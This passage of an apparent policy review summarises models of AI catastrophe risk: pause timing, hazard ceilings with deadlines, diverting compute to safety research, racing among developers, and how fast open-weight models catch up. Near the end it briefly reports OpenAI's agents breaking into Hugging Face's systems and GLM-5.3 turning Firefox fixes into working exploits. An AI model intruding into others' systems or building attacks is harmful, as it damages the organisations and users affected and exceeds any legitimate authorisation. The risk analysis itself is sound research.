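Moving all compute to safety research gives that research 20 times its usual compute, but Gan assumes that safety knowledge then grows only 2.7 times as fast. This is because, in the model, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

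### Early or late

Gan also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes up only the last 3 months. The chance of catastrophe is about 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, about 65 percent over the last 3 months.

An early pause therefore adds little risk. Pausing at the start adds about 0.002 a month to the cumulative hazard, while pausing just before the end adds about 0.6 a month and leaves hardly any later hazard for new knowledge to reduce. A government that waited until AI models were clearly dangerous could miss most of the benefit of pausing.

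The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It most wants to slow down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. It therefore considers a fixed limit on research compute a poor tool, because most of the time gained comes while capabilities are still low. Bostrom argues similarly for a short pause near the end.

Gan tested this by letting the productivity of safety research rise with capability and by letting old knowledge become less useful for newer models. The pause lasts 12 months in each case and moves the capability compute to safety:

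| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

A long wait is worthwhile only in the last case, and even there an immediate pause leaves the risk at 30 percent, three percentage points higher than a long wait does. So the timing of the pause matters less than whether knowledge about early models carries over to later ones. If it doesn't, the risk after a year's pause roughly doubles. But Gan tried only a threefold rise in productivity, and a larger one would strengthen the case for waiting.

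### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks when a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk will stay below some ceiling and that safety rules won't delay AI by more than a fixed time.

The scenario's 12-month deadline applies to every level of capability and represents the time a rival country would need to catch up if American progress stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some outside support for a figure of about a year. It puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work closely.

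The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. The AI Futures Project used 1 percent each in its example and acknowledged that this was enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Without safety work, the final model's state risk of 2.82 a month is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. At its usual share of compute, safety research would then remove less than 4.8 percent of later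 hazard a month, compared with the 8.3 percent Gan assumes.

That minimum is optimistic, because it leaves no compute for building the next model. Gan therefore describes a workable plan, in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research at its usual share removes at least 5.8 percent of later hazard each month. Between 4.8 and 5.8 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

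At 5.8 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. But customers get no service until the takeoff period ends after 30 months, so over five years they lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as the assumed 8.3 percent, another version of the plan would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent.

The ceiling alone guarantees little safety. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's chance of catastrophe is 8 percent because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. The plan also requires measuring the hazard, which nobody knows how to do.

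If a regulator enforces only the hazard ceiling, the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's version of the rule, which slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling, delays AI by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator instead sets fixed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, the dates are known in advance but the risk is not. Gan compared these rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. The fixed shares always lowered the probability of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points in one case and raised it by 24 in another.

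### Safety research without delay

Extra safety research doesn't have to slow AI progress if it uses compute that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Using the diverted compute mostly at the start, when there is the most hazard left to reduce, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any level of capability. Also allowing cuts to capability research, within the same limits, lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

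Whether it is better to take safety compute from customers than from capability research depends on what happens to research compute when the takeoff period ends. If it then moves to customers, they gain a lot from an early finish, so they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer. If most of it can't move, they lose little from delay, and capability research should supply some of the safety compute too. A very large research budget has the same effect, because cutting it causes less delay. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the better source once it uses more than 64 percent of compute. The case for taking safety compute only from customers may therefore not apply to real companies.

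### Starting from a lower risk

Gan reran the ceiling and deadline calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the minimum productivity of safety research didn't change. This offers limited reassurance because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so safety research still has to reduce the final hazard by a factor of 57.

A regulator who kept the original ceiling of 0.0492 would have a much easier task. The last two columns show how much later hazard safety research must remove each month, at its usual share of compute, for both promises to be possible:

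| Full-speed risk | Risk after a 12-month pause | Gan's scaled ceiling, per month | Minimum with scaled ceiling | Minimum with original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.049 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.010 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.0037 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.0018 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

In the last row, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could go at full speed without reaching the original ceiling. So the initial risk estimate matters a great deal to anyone with a fixed level of acceptable risk.

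The percentage-point reduction in risk from delay also shrinks. The pause removes 35 points in the first row and about 3 in the last, though it removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard. Safety research paid for by customers lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent, a fall of 11 points instead of 24.

### What the results depend on

Gan chose the mathematical form of every part of the model, including how steeply danger rises with capability and how quickly extra safety compute loses its effect, and assumed an equal split between state risk and step risk. Doubling the assumed length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months lowers the minimum productivity only slightly, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent a month, but raises the share of five years' services that customers lose under the learn-first plan from 13 to 43 percent.

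The productivity of safety research matters most, and no one has measured it. To use Gan's results, a regulator would need evidence that the monthly reduction was at least 5.8 percent, and there is currently no good reason to prefer that figure to 1 percent or 20 percent.

The model also assumes that the regulator sets sensible rules and that the developer follows them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate it badly. Gan treats the rival country as a fixed deadline in this model and studies competition between companies separately.

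These papers are all by one author, Gan, and date from October and November 2026. No journal has yet reviewed them. They share one model, so agreement between them adds no support for their conclusions. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself. The pause arithmetic is easy to verify by hand, but the larger simulations need independent replication.

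Gan's main results assume that the danger ends as soon as AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because a system still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, the learn-first plan looks much less safe. When that plan barely stays within the ceiling, the finished model still has a state risk of about 0.025 a month. Even if safety research continued at its usual rate, the chance of catastrophe over the following year would be 19 percent, more than twice the risk over the whole takeoff period.

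## Do cheaper algorithms add risk by adding developers and racing?

Gan's takeoff model follows a single developer, but several companies are building advanced AI, and better algorithms can bring in more. Suppose a milestone arrives in five years, either because the leading company bought far more chips or because researchers found a better way to train models. Only the company that bought the chips can use them, and a large data centre is hard to hide, but anyone with enough computing power can copy a published method.

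### Who gains from cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given ability. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability, so the developers who spend the most also advance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Hobbyists could then repeat the 2017 result, while anyone still spending $1,000 could aim for higher accuracy. The idea comes from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about models that need less training data.

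The two effects mean the best-funded developers reach each dangerous ability first and others follow. Followers close the gap only where ability has a ceiling. One example is reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

Chips and algorithms differ less than they first seem to, because cheaper chips have the same two effects as better algorithms. Only higher spending favours the leader alone. Algorithms also don't always spread to other developers. OpenAI published the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. Until it spreads, a secret method can widen the leader's advantage much as a private stock of chips does. Methods that save more compute in larger training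 runs, as the Transformer seems to, also help the richest developers most.

Published methods are harder to regulate than chips. A few cloud companies probably own much of the world's AI computing power, so governments can watch the largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues think this would cover the most severe risks for a time. But a rule with a fixed training-compute threshold covers less each year, because the same ability takes less compute to reach. At MIRI's catch-up rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a year.

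### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models spread abilities even faster, because their users don't have to train anything. Their lag behind the best closed models shows how long a new ability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better. Requiring a higher score gives six months. The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, which is also about six months of progress at 15 points a year, so six months is probably closer to the truth. Even six months may be too short, since open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.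 *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

The lag in hacking ability matters more for risk. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

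It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. AISI's comparison used closed models released before the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026. In October, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using different tests.

These lags also limit what a pause can achieve. Pilz and colleagues argue that a coordinated pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous ability. A 12-month pause covering only the leading companies would last longer than most of the measured lags, so followers might catch up before it ended. Followers might take longer than usual, because they would have less new work to copy.

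### Adding up the hazard

If each of n developers independently adds a hazard rate λ, the total rate is nλ and the cumulative hazard over a window of T years is

H = n × λ × T

Suppose two developers each carry a hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 10 years. The cumulative hazard H is 2 × 0.005 × 10 = 0.10, and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If better algorithms halve the window to 5 years but triple the number of developers to six, H rises to 6 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.15 and the probability rises to 13.9 percent. With the same hazard per developer, halving the window lowers H only if the number of developers less than doubles.

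The risk also depends on how far followers lag behind the leader, because a longer lag gives them less time at a dangerous level of ability. Suppose the danger ends for everyone when the leader reaches advanced AI, 12 months after reaching the dangerous level. If the leader got there by buying chips, perhaps only two others reach the dangerous level, each six months behind. The three developers then spend a total of 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 months there. If the progress came from a published algorithm, six smaller developers might also reach that level, each nine months behind the leader. They would spend three months there each, raising the total to 42 months. If each developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month at that level, the probability of catastrophe is 11.3 percent in the first case and 19.0 percent in the second, even though the leader takes 12 months in both.

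Smaller developers may not be equally dangerous. They run fewer copies of their models, but they may also have fewer safety staff. If each carried a tenth of the leader's hazard, the probability in the second case would be 12.1 percent.

The formula also assumes that developers fail independently of one another. Suppose three developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1 percent. If the only danger is a flaw in a training method all three use, so that either all fail or none does, the chance is 10 percent. Developers who copy each other's methods probably copy some of the flaws, so the true total is likely somewhere in between.

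Competition can instead push the total above the simple formula's figure, because λ rises with n if rivals make each developer hurry.

### Gan's model of a race

Gan extends the takeoff model to several companies that each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all, while earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, three racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule, which sets one research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to about 6 percent:

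| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

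The difference comes from how each side values a month of delay. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083. About 0.005 of the difference is because the company ignores the losses its speed imposes on rivals, and the other 0.075 comes from the risk of losing the prize.

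Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at the 18-month speed, so the 18 months is an input to the model. The benefit of the common rule also depends on a guess about how productive safety research is, and on the risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

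A rule this strict would nearly stop capability research for years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47 percent. The model also leaves out other dangers during the extra 51 months, but even if they totaled 1 percent a year, they would add only about 4 percentage points.

More safety spending helps much less if the race continues. If every company puts 25 percent of its compute into safety research instead of 5, the risk falls to 4.1 percent under the common rule. But racing companies respond by raising capability research to 75 percent of compute, and their risk is still 53.6 percent. If only one company adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. The voluntary safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit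 on speed, so in the model the race continues as before.

Counting developers can also understate the added risk. In Gan's model, going from two racing companies to three multiplies cumulative hazard by about 1.8, compared with 1.5 if each company added the same amount. All of that increase comes from racing, because Gan assumes that an extra company leaves the industry's hazard unchanged at a given speed. In another version, where each company adds a fixed hazard of its own, companies don't necessarily race harder as more join, but total risk still rises with every company from one to five.

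Cheaper algorithms speed up the race only if they bring in companies with a real chance of winning. Under Gan's formula, a company that would arrive four months after the leader has about three quarters of the leader's odds of winning, and one that would arrive a year after has about 40 percent of the leader's odds. Close followers are therefore serious competitors. A hobbyist several years behind would have little effect on the race but could still misuse a dangerous model.

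### When developers share their findings

Publishing research can slow the race in this model. If every company immediately publishes every capability finding, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each company's research also advances all its rivals, so the danger it creates and the months it saves are spread equally across the industry. Each company then makes the same trade-off between risk and speed as it would under the common rule, and all of them slow to that rule's pace.

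Gan points out several ways that real releases differ from the model. Companies publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can use the findings too. The model also fixes the number of companies, so it leaves out the access effect, which publication would strengthen. An open-weight release usually shares a finished model that trails the frontier by months, so it gives outsiders a dangerous ability without removing the leaders' reason to race.

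### More resources and arrival risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model of competition, which separates when AGI arrives from how dangerous it is on arrival. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

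Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the arrival risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, presumably because each would suffer the consequences if a rival achieved it first.

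A better algorithm available to everyone is like extra resources for every firm, because each can do more training with the same chips. If so, better algorithms bring AGI closer without necessarily making its arrival more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and cautious public entry into the race can each help in some conditions. Their result is theoretical, so we can't tell from it whether the AI industry is currently above or below the critical size.

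### The case for wider access

Wider access might lower the hazard as well as add to it. In the example where the window halves and the number of developers triples, wider access would have to cut each developer's hazard by a third to keep the total the same.

One argument for wider access is that it helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI has evidence of this problem from GLM-5.3, which turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks,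 for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Defenders can also benefit without wider access. The leading companies can use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare. This may not work in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for something a weaker model designed. Controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment may help more there.

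Safety research by outsiders is a better argument for openness, because some of it, including work by AISI staff, requires access to a model's weights. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving trusted researchers controlled access instead. This would provide some of the same benefit without an irreversible release, but it would also let the companies or governments that control access decide who can check their work.

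Wider access could also prevent a single company or government from gaining overwhelming power, which matters for the total risk because Ord counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. But if progress is accelerating, developers behind the leader may be unable to restrain it. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a developer following the same path four months behind would be less than halfway up the capability scale when the leader finished.
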